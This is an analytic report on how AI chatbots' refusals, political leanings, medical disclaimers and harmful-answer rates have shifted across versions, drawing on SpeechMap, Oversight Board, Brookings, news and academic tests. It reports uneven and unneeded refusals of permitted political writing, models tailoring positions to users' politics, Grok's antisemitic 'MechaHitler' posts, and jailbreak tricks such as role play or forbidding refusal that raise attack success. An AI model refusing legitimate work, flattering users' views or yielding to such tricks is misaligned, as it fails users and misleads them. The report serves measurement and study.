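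The evidence depends on xAI's claim that it changed only the system prompt. Since SpeechMap publishes its questions and data, xAI could have written the new prompt with those questions in mind, so the improvement might be smaller on other contentious requests. The retest doesn't show whether Grok became more willing to help with dangerous requests, or how the change affected its own political answers, which are separate from its willingness to write what a user asks for.

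The system prompt affected both modes of grok-4-fast in about the same way. The two modes of the later Grok 4.20 scored very differently, 98.2% with reasoning and 62.6% without. SpeechMap suggests that training a model to reason can change other behavior as a side effect, or that xAI may have adjusted the model's willingness to answer only in reasoning mode. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

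This gap can be mistaken for drift. If a tester ran Grok 4.20 with reasoning one month and without it the next, the model would appear to have become much stricter. Users would see the same change if a company made the non-reasoning mode the default or sent more of them to it. Other models have smaller gaps. With the newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 35.8% with reasoning and 29.0% without.

### What happened when the judge changed

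SpeechMap switched from its original judge, GPT-4o, to Grok-4.1-fast mainly to save money, and the cost of judging one model fell from $9.91 to $0.66. It relabeled all stored answers with the new judge, so the effect of the switch is known.

About 31,000 of the 569,000 labels changed, or roughly 5%. About 97% of the changes were into or out of the evasive category, which is the hardest to judge. Some models, for example, refuse a request and then write exactly what the user wanted. The overall share of complete answers barely moved, from 63.8% to 63.6%, because about 11,200 answers lost the label "complete" and about 10,400 gained it.

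For single models, the changes often did not cancel out.

| Model | GPT-4o as judge | Grok-4.1-fast as judge | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini (Microsoft) | 53.7% | 64.3% | +10.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 82.5% | 74.6% | −8.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.1% | 20.8% | −6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.9% | 29.0% | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.5% | 50.7% | −3.8 |

Anthropic's models appear to have become more permissive between Claude Haiku 4.5 and the later Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 7.8 points using GPT-4o's labels and 8.2 using Grok's (ignoring that Sonnet is a larger model). But if a chart uses the old judge's score for Haiku and the new judge's score for Sonnet, the increase shrinks by about three quarters, to 1.9 points, even though the answers are the same.

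Changing the judge also changes a company's index. Anthropic's was 42.9 with the old judge and 39.3 with the new one. A chart that switched judges between two months would make Anthropic seem 3.6 points stricter, even if the company had not released or changed anything.

Averaging the scores of several Claude models doesn't remove this error, because they moved in the same direction. All five Claude entries in SpeechMap's list of the largest changes fell. Models from one company may hedge in similar ways, so two judges that disagree about one Claude answer are likely to disagree about many. SpeechMap observed that the models whose scores fell most often scored poorly with both judges, while the scores of older and weaker models with messy answers rose most.

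It isn't obvious which judge is better. Before switching, SpeechMap tested several candidates on 400 answers that GPT-4o had already labeled, 100 from each category. Most agreed with GPT-4o on a little under 80%. Where the candidates broadly agreed with each other but not with GPT-4o, the project reviewed the answers again and corrected some of GPT-4o's labels, so the old scores also contained mistakes.

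Using an xAI model to judge a ranking that includes xAI is also a conflict of interest. But there is no sign that it helped the company, whose index moved by a point or less.

SpeechMap describes the shifts as minor and unimportant for following trends. That is reasonable for a change as large as the one in grok-4-fast, and for anyone who uses the rescored data throughout. It is less safe to assume for small changes, because the standard deviation of the shift across models was 1.8 points. A difference of three or four points between an old published score and a new one could therefore come from the judge alone, as could a difference of even six points for Claude models.

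### Criticizing governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) examined whether models are less likely to criticize governments that punish criticism. The Board is a group of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, and a trust funded by Meta pays for it.

In March 2026, the Board sent ten models from six companies seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board tested four targets in each place and sent each request five times, which produced 13,524 usable answers.

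The models refused requests for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% of the time for the restrictive ones. There was no such gap for the other requests. The models declined to give yes-or-no opinions on leaders 41% of the time for both groups, and refused to justify or satirize violence 94% of the time for the permissive places and 92% for the restrictive ones.

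The Board's statistical model, which accounts for differences between models, places and targets, estimates that the odds of refusing a flyer or limerick were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1). The interval is wide, largely because ten places are a small sample, but it excludes equal odds.

These figures were measured once, in March 2026, so they show a difference between countries but not whether the models were becoming more or less willing to criticize either group. Comparing the figures with SpeechMap's would not show this either, partly because the Board counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal, whereas SpeechMap has a separate category for evasive answers. The Board also turned off the cloud providers' optional filters and told the models to follow instructions exactly, so refusal rates in a consumer app could be higher.

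Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of the flyers and limericks about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 0% and 30%. Meta's claim of a refusal rate below 2% on debated topics may well be accurate for the questions it used, but it is a poor guide to requests such as a flyer about the king of Thailand. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, which fits its high SpeechMap score after the new system prompt.

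Some of the other figures for individual models appear to be mislabeled. Gemini 3 Flash refused no flyers or limericks according to the text, but it refused 25% of those about Taiwan according to a table in the same document. The text and the table match almost exactly if the labels for Google's and DeepSeek's models are swapped in one of them, and the labels for the two GPT-5 models are swapped as well. The apparent mistake doesn't affect the overall rates of 14% and 34%.

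Some refusals cite restrictive local laws, but it is unclear whether those laws cause them. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, declined to criticize the king of Thailand and cited the country's laws against insulting the monarchy. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behavior is unreliable, and the results for Taiwan are a strong reason to doubt that the models are following local law. Taiwan has no actively enforced law of this kind, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Caution about subjects that are sensitive in China would explain this better than obedience to local law. The Board says it cannot determine the cause, which could lie in the training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or a combination.

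### How much should a chatbot be willing to write?

SpeechMap argues for fewer refusals because people now use language models to write, search and argue, so whoever decides what the models refuse also influences what people can easily say. The rules for these decisions are often unclear and unevenly applied. The Oversight Board adds that international human rights law strongly protects political criticism. A refusal built into a model can also spread to every product that uses the model, and the businesses selling those products may not notice.

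Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and in one refusal it wrote that it could not criticize "any other political leader" for a protest either. It then wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Calling every refusal censorship would be an exaggeration, since users can still write the flyer without help, and a company can reasonably decide that its chatbot should not write political attacks. Uneven refusals are harder to defend because the help people got from this model depended on whom they wanted to criticize.

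One argument for caution is that handing out a flyer can be dangerous, and the company may not know whether the user is in Australia or Thailand. Several models' refusals mentioned safety. Warning the user about the legal risk and then writing the flyer would address much of this concern, at least for adults who can decide for themselves.

There is some evidence that a model trained to refuse less will also help with worse requests. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused only 73% and 72% of the Board's requests involving violence, while every other model refused at least 91%. Gemini 3 Flash provided an argument for violence against the authorities 46% of the time when asked for one. But Llama 4 Maverick, which refused no flyers or limericks about permissive countries, still refused 91% of the violent requests.

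Critics of Llama 4 were also concerned about the accuracy of its answers. According to AI Magazine (2025), the LGBTQ rights organization GLAAD reported that some answers referred to conversion therapy, which major medical and psychological organizations have condemned. GLAAD objected that treating discredited claims as one side of a debate gives them legitimacy. Refusal rates don't measure this problem, because a false answer still counts as an answer. SpeechMap has a similar limitation, since its judge checks whether the model did what the user asked, though according to the project, a score of 100% was never meant to be the goal.

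Others questioned Meta's motives. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Axios that the company's move was "a pretty blatant ideological play" to please the Trump administration. Meta's overall refusal rate can't settle that dispute. A model could reach 2% by answering more requests from everyone, or by answering more from conservatives while refusing the same requests from progressives as before. To tell these apart, researchers would need to give Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 matched requests from both sides and measure each side's refusal rate separately.

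## Grok's changes and the retests of political leaning since 2025

Elon Musk, who controls xAI, complained publicly about Grok's answers and promised to fix them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports that the dispute began in 2023, when an early test placed Grok left of center and xAI promised to make it more neutral. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, so outsiders can compare changes in its answers with changes in its instructions.

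### From May to July 2025

In May 2025, an xAI employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt. Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled the instruction, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

In June, Grok wrote that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim several studies support. A user on X, Musk's social network, objected that Grok was too progressive. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix.

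On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI told Grok in the system prompt to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. By 8 July, users were complaining that Grok had tilted to the right. In one reply, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank (Fortune, 2025).

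Around the same time, Grok published antisemitic posts in which it called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Hitler's leadership, The Decoder reports. xAI apologized and temporarily withdrew the new instructions. The timing suggests that the instructions contributed to the posts. In a later article, The Decoder instead blames xAI's neglect of safety guidelines and users who steered Grok toward such statements. Both explanations could be right, since a chatbot with looser instructions is probably easier to steer.

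xAI kept editing. On 11 July, it told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Musk also intervened over single replies. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, he apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low fertility instead, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*.

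Willison (2025) quotes xAI's 15 July explanation of two faults in its new model, Grok 4. The model has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's independent analysis.

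This explanation covers Grok 4's later behavior, not the original posts. It also shows that the answers of a chatbot with web search can change when the web changes, even if its weights and system prompt stay the same. Readers can't predict everything Grok will do from its published prompt. According to The Decoder, Grok 4's prompt had no instruction to consult Musk's opinions, yet the model looked them up when a user asked about immigration policy.

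### The New York Times test

The *New York Times* tried to measure the effect of these edits. Its reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research center at the University of Chicago, through the API with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok replied that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics" when given the 16 May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

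By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. The strength of this evidence depends on how many answers moved left. The paired test gives a z of only 0.5 if 22 moved right and 19 left, but 2.6 if 22 moved right, 8 moved left and 11 did not change. Some may well have moved left, since heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that answers on social issues did, though The Decoder says only that they still leaned left.

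Grok's move to the right was also uneven. According to heise, xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts shifted the answers significantly to the left, and xAI reversed it within days. This brief shift may exaggerate one of the most striking examples of the move to the right, in which Grok's answer on the number of genders went from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two by 11 July. If the first answer came from the temporary version, part of the change was a return to how Grok had answered before.

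The method isolates the effect of the prompt well, as long as the reporters used the same model throughout. The *Times* also tested a business version that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is strong evidence that the instructions caused much of the public version's slant. xAI later also used a new prompt to make grok-4-fast refuse less.

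Brookings thinks fine-tuning, a form of post-training, is the most likely cause of Grok's shift. xAI may also have retrained the model, but the results of a test that changed the prompt can be explained without retraining. Retraining is also not the simplest explanation for a correction that Musk delivered the day after he promised it.

### The Brookings retest

In autumn 2025, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, tested whether chatbots in general had moved right since Donald Trump returned to office. They chose five mainstream chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok) and two from conservative social networks, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. They gave each one the Political Compass Test and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz. Exact scores on the Political Compass Test depend heavily on wording. Pew's quiz has 16 questions,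 some about the political parties, and places people on a single scale from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

The researchers used David Rozado's 2024 wording, asking each chatbot for "a sense of your preferences" and telling it to pick one of the listed options. They opened a new chat for each question and collected three answers. If a chatbot declined, they repeated the instruction to choose an option up to five times. They filled in each quiz once per chatbot, using its most common answer to each question or, if all three differed, the middle one.

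Choosing the most common answer makes a chatbot look more consistent than it is. A model that agrees with a statement 70% of the time will agree in at least two of three tries 78% of the time. Brookings acknowledges that its method hides such inconsistency. Arya's answers varied on 42.5% of the questions and were sometimes garbled, such as "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree".

Of the five mainstream chatbots, only Grok had clearly moved right on the compass since Rozado's tests. The researchers found no evidence that the others had meaningfully changed their answers to suit Washington, and those that answered still leaned left. The result shows almost nothing about Gemini, because it refused every question despite the reminders. The comparison also doesn't show when Grok moved, only that it was after Rozado's tests. The *Times* test is much better evidence of the timing.

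The two conservative chatbots gave very different results. Arya was the furthest right of the seven on both axes of the compass and fell into the most conservative group on Pew's quiz. Truth Search scored on the left in both quizzes, although it cited only a few outlets, all conservative. Truth Social runs it on Perplexity, an AI search service, and seems to have changed little except the sources.

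The researchers also happened to observe a change in Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly chose an option and always added context about the debate. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September, refused far more often, even after several reminders. When it did choose, it sometimes said the choice was arbitrary and did not reflect any opinion.

Brookings suggests that Anthropic had added safeguards. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes two ways the company could have done so. Since early 2024, it has trained models on traits that include discussing topics such as abortion without taking sides. It also regularly updates the system prompt on its website, and by November that prompt told Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions. The researchers used the website, so either could explain the refusals. Asking both models the same questions through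 the API, without Anthropic's prompt, would help separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt.

### Why one score is not enough

Pew's quiz classed Grok as an "establishment liberal", even though Grok had moved right on the compass. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because a chatbot can move right and still be on the left.

The two quizzes could also disagree about the direction of a change. Suppose a chatbot moves three points right on economic questions and one point left on social ones. A quiz that gives economics 70% of the weight would show a move of

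0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8 points to the right

while one that gives it only 20% would show

0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, a slight move to the left.

The numbers are invented, but the *Times* found a similar split between Grok's economic and social answers. A single score therefore depends partly on how many questions of each kind the quiz includes. Pew's quiz also works less well for chatbots because it asks people to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, and nearly every chatbot either gave both parties 50 or didn't answer.

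An average can also hide large differences between topics. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-played political dilemmas, such as a dispute over a union. Three judge models scored the replies from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Grok averaged −7.8, while the other seven averaged between 25 and 39. Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios (standard deviation 31) that its average was not significantly different from zero.

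Zero may not be the right midpoint, however. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced reply, the judges scored it +15.5 on average. Measured from that score, Grok is about 23 points to the right, and Llama, the most liberal model, is about 23 points to the left. Grok's lean would then be statistically significant, but this midpoint comes from only one reply.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

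Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, compared Grok 3 with the newer Grok 4.3. He wrote scripts for five kinds of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, who described their views on abortion in ordinary conversation. Each user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. He ran 50 conversations per user type with Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 in July. GPT-5.5 rated each position Grok took from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). A reply that described both sides without choosing one counted as a refusal.

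| User | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average position | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | – | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Grok 3 took a position in 26% of its answers to liberal users and 7% of its answers to conservative users. Grok 4.3 did so in 22% and 25%, respectively. The fall for liberals could easily be chance (z ≈ 1.1), but the rise for conservatives is too large to be chance (z ≈ 5.8). The three answers from each conversation are not independent, but even if they had always matched, z for the rise would be about 3.3.

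Grok 4.3 was also more likely than Grok 3 to take a position when first asked. Grok 3 did so in only 3 of 250 conversations, while Grok 4.3 did so in 33. A tester who asked only once would have learned almost nothing about Grok 3's position.

Grok's answers to strongly liberal users changed most. Grok 3 nearly always supported legal abortion when it answered them, while Grok 4.3 averaged slightly below the middle of the scale. Timoneda concludes that the newer version stopped accommodating liberals but still accommodated conservatives. The answers to strongly conservative users fit that conclusion, although Grok 3 took a position in only two of its answers to them. But Grok did not move to the right with every group, since moderate conservatives received less restrictive answers from Grok 4.3 than from Grok 3.

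Averaging the scores with refusals counted as neutral hides nearly all of this. With each refusal scored as 5, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72. Without refusals, the averages are 5.74 and 3.58, a gap more than five times as large. But this second comparison is also skewed, because Grok 4.3 took positions with conservative users much more often than Grok 3 did, and its answers to them lower its average. Comparing the same kind of user across versions, as the table does, avoids most of this problem.

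The evidence comes from one topic and one judge, and some groups received very few answers. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change or caused it by accident, though it fits Musk's public aims. Nobody can repeat the February half of the comparison because Grok 3 is no longer available, and the comparison exists only because Timoneda had saved the conversations. Other researchers could score those with a different judge, but they can't ask Grok 3 about another subject. Nor can they learn what it would have told a user who had revealed no views, since the February conversations didn't include one.

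The July conversations also show why testers should start a new chat for each question. After the abortion questions, the users brought up guns for the first time, asking whether people should have free access to them. Among Grok 4.3's answers that took a position, 16 of the 46 to strongly conservative users were simply "Yes", compared with none of the 119 to liberal users.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure bias

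In October 2025, OpenAI published a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an angry liberal slant to an angry conservative one. A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side unfairly, and refusing without a reason that the Model Spec allows. It combines them into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

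GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of GPT-4o and o3, which reached 0.107 and 0.138 at worst. Refusals were rare. The score doesn't measure which way an answer leans, so it can't be used to tell whether ChatGPT moved left or right. But strongly worded liberal prompts made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, nearly a tenth of those could be biased and OpenAI's estimate would still be correct. Brookings objects that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce the test.

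Anthropic made public its November test, which has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political viewpoints. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores a pair as even-handed if both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. It also records how often the tested model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

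| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Grok's 96% even-handedness score is compatible with its move to the right on the compass, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still pick conservative answers in a quiz. Sonnet 4.5 could decline many of Brookings' questions but only 3% of Anthropic's requests because most of Anthropic's requests were for arguments, essays or analysis, not the model's own opinion.

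The ranking has some weaknesses. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their companies' system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledges that prompts can noticeably affect the scores. It also used its own model, Claude, as the judge. GPT-5's judgments agreed with Claude's on 92% of pairs, but the two differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair that Claude failed, in which one answer only said that the issue was complex. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether an evasive answer counts as fair.

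The tests handle refusals in quite different ways.

| Test | What counts as bias | What happens to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | A position left or right of center | Up to five reminders; if the chatbot still refuses, there is no answer to score |
| Timoneda | Treating users differently because of their politics | Reported separately for each kind of user and left out of the average position |
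| OpenAI | Any of five faults in an answer | One of the five faults, unless the Model Spec justifies it |
| Anthropic | Helping one side more than the other | A separate rate, though refusing only one side also makes a pair uneven |

A company could therefore improve its result on one test while doing worse on another. Training a chatbot never to choose a side would remove it from Brookings' chart and reduce one of the faults OpenAI measures. If the chatbot also began to decline requests for persuasive essays, Anthropic would record more refusals.

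Anthropic's later results barely differ from those of November. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for improvement, though the test could still reveal a large decline. In the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, a document about the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic describes the results as mixed compared with Mythos 5, but that summary combines bias with harmful requests and users' wellbeing.

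Another limitation of Anthropic's test is that it uses only single requests, so a model could pass it and still treat users differently depending on their politics. In Timoneda's longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone, but its position averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want their models to be neutral.

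### The Washington Post test

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* tested several models through the API with more than two dozen political questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, limiting answers to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter classified each answer as making left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. To check consistency, the newspaper asked every question five times and had a judge model classify the repeats. The judge model agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases.

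OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

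Google and OpenAI said they couldn't reproduce the results, although Google objected only to the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude, which is usually with more room for context. SpaceX, which now offers Grok, did not respond. Schaul discloses that the newspaper has a content partnership with OpenAI.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, and the repeat on LessWrong supports it for GPT-5.5, which gave far fewer one-sided answers when the test had no word limit and fewer questions. The limit may have made one-sided answers more likely, but Gemini almost always mentioned two positions within 30 words, so the limit can't fully explain why OpenAI's model gave so many more one-sided answers than Gemini.

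People can also disagree about whether a chatbot should always give both sides. Gemini did so when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and no other model argued for conquest. Still, when the Dartmouth and Stanford researchers surveyed 10,000 Americans about answers from older models, people preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party's position. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that a small change to the prompt made many of those models more neutral.

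The *Post*'s results don't measure change over time, and comparing them with earlier tests can be misleading. Arya was the furthest right of the seven chatbots Brookings tested in 2025, but in the *Post*'s test it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, but the difference in method alone might also explain the reversal. Brookings made Arya choose from a list on the website, while the *Post* had it write short answers through the API.

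## Medical warnings, harmful requests and crisis answers across model generations

A chatbot can become less cautious without refusing less often, for example by answering a medical question as fully as before but leaving out the warning that it is not a doctor. It can also replace outright refusals with answers that withhold only the dangerous part, which looks like a large change when refusals are counted. Comparisons of models released between 2022 and 2026 show both patterns, as well as a sharp change in how ChatGPT responded to users who seemed to be losing touch with reality.

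### Disclaimers on medical answers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models' answers contained a medical disclaimer. They collected 500 questions that people commonly type into search engines, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. They added 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions, each with a question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They sent every item to each model three times through the API, then checked the answers for phrases such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

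| Release year | Models | Average share of answers to questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (16.5%), GPT-4 Turbo (14.7%), Grok Beta (6%) | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash (57.2%), Claude 3 Opus (7.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.5%) | 7.5% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.1%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.8%), GPT-4.5 (0%), Grok 3 (0%) | 0.97% |

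Sharma and colleagues questioned all the models between 27 February and 12 April 2025, so the years are release dates, not dates of testing.

The 2022 figure is the least certain because it comes from one model, listed only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022)". ChatGPT launched on a GPT-3.5 model that year, but OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 Turbo through the API in March 2023 and later replaced the version behind that name several times. By early 2025, the undated name most likely pointed to the January 2024 snapshot. If the researchers tested that snapshot, their oldest data point comes from a model released after GPT-4 Turbo. The version could matter a great deal, since Cui and colleagues found that the January 2024 snapshot answered harmful prompts far more often than the March 2023 one.

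Sharma and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the yearly averages, of which there were only four, and found a fall of 8.1 percentage points a year (p = 0.028). Without the doubtful 2022 average, the fall is 5.7 points a year and p rises to 0.052.

The change was also more abrupt than the averages suggest. The 2023 and 2025 figures weight every model equally. If the 2024 figure does too, Gemini 1.5 Flash alone accounts for about 85% of it, and the other eight models average only 1.3%. In that case, disclaimers had nearly disappeared from most companies' models by 2024, and the decline looks gradual because one Google model still often included them.

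Comparing models from one company avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. About three fifths of GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers were in answers about mental health. It included one in 80.7% of those answers, but in only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety. Answers about drug interactions, where a mistake can do serious harm, therefore had almost no disclaimers even before the decline.

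The images provide the strongest evidence of change within a single model. The rate of disclaimers on mammograms fell from 11.7% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to 1.7% for the August version and zero for the November version. The drop between May and August is too large to be chance, even if the three runs of each image are counted as one observation (z ≈ 6.3).

The study reports that the share of medical image answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure is probably wrong. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers on images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only on skin images (3.1%). But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The average for the four models is about 10.4%, ten times the published figure, so the decimal point may be misplaced. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave disclaimers on chest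 X-rays more often than Gemini 1.5 Flash had (54.1%).

### Advice to see a doctor

Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements about the model's own limits as disclaimers. They did not count "I suggest you consult your physician", so an answer that referred the user to a doctor could be recorded as having no disclaimer.

For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues sent 227 real patients' questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025. GPT-4o rated each answer on a five-step scale, from no disclaimer or referral to urgent advice to seek medical care. About 97% of the answers advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse. All four models gave more urgent advice for more urgent cases.

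Both studies tested Grok 3. It gave no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' test, but 89% of its answers in the later study told the patient to see a doctor, either soon or urgently. Someone who asked it about a worrying symptom would therefore usually have been told to seek care, even if the answer didn't remind them that a machine had written it.

This doesn't show that the decline in disclaimers was harmless. Reis and colleagues chose patients with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone, which makes a referral the obvious reply. They left out questions that relied on images or laboratory reports. They recorded only the strongest kind of advice in each answer, so their scale can't show how many referrals came with a disclaimer. They tested each model once, so their results don't show whether referrals had become more or less common since 2022.

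Other studies suggest that the disclaimer rate depends heavily on the question. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, GPT-4o included an explicit disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues found rates between zero and 11.7% for GPT-4o on mammograms. A question that mentions a disabled child may prompt more caution than "What does my chest X-ray mean?", though differences in the version of GPT-4o or the definition of a disclaimer could also explain part of the gap.

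*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on questions about back pain. The models gave health disclaimers on all 25 text questions and none of the five image questions. The text rate is higher than the one in the 2025 row of the table, probably because the two studies asked different questions and counted different phrases rather than because disclaimers had come back.

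The reason for the decline is unknown. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, suggests that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win users' trust (O'Donnell, *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*). Sharma and colleagues found that models that diagnosed the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). That correlation doesn't show that accuracy caused the drop, because newer models are usually more accurate and anything else that changed with each release would produce the same pattern. Anthropic said it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions, according to an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so explicitly in 1.8% of its answers to Sharma and colleagues' questions, but the company may count a suggestion to see a doctor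 as an acknowledgment.

It is also uncertain whether disclaimers protect anyone. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which they barely affected what users thought or did, and another in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a health professional. A disclaimer is probably less useful than a clear referral to someone with chest pain, but more useful to someone who wants to know how far to trust an explanation of a blood test.

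### Fewer refusals and more harmful answers

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared four models with their successors on prompts written to draw out harmful answers. Twenty-six experienced testers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behavior. Half were text only, and the other half made the same requests with an image. Testers used tricks such as role play, scrambled text or forbidding the model to refuse. People who didn't know which model had written an answer rated it from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), giving 82,256 ratings over two rounds.

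Ford and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose by 8 percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and by 10 points from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5. It fell by 7 points for Mistral's Pixtral models and by 5 points for Alibaba's Qwen models.

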